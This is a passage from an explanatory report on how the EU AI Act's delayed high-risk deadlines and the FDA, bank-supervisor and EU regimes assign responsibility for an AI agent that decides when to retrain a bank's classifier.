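The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments appear to have adopted these as fixed dates, but a company should confirm them in the consolidated text before planning around them. The rules for providers of general-purpose models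 have applied since August 2025.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Civil-society groups objected that people would go without the protections for longer. For a company planning to use an update agent, the standards matter more than the dates because they could determine how detailed its plan for future changes must be.

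### Who is responsible for an agent's decision

All three regimes hold an organisation responsible for the model. The manufacturer answers to the FDA, the bank to its supervisors, and the provider or the organisation using the system to EU authorities. Under the EU Act, a provider must be a person, a company or another body, so an agent cannot be one. The OCC's framework comes closest to treating an agent as a decision-maker, because it covers agents' permissions and people's ability to stop them. None of the three appears to have specific rules for an agent that decides when to retrain another model.

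The bank can close much of this gap by listing the update agent in the classifier's inventory entry, along with the person responsible for the agent and its LLM, instructions and permissions. If any of these changed, the bank would have to retest the agent, even if the classifier stayed the same. The approval file described earlier names the people responsible for one release, but someone must also be responsible for the updates the agent decided not to propose.
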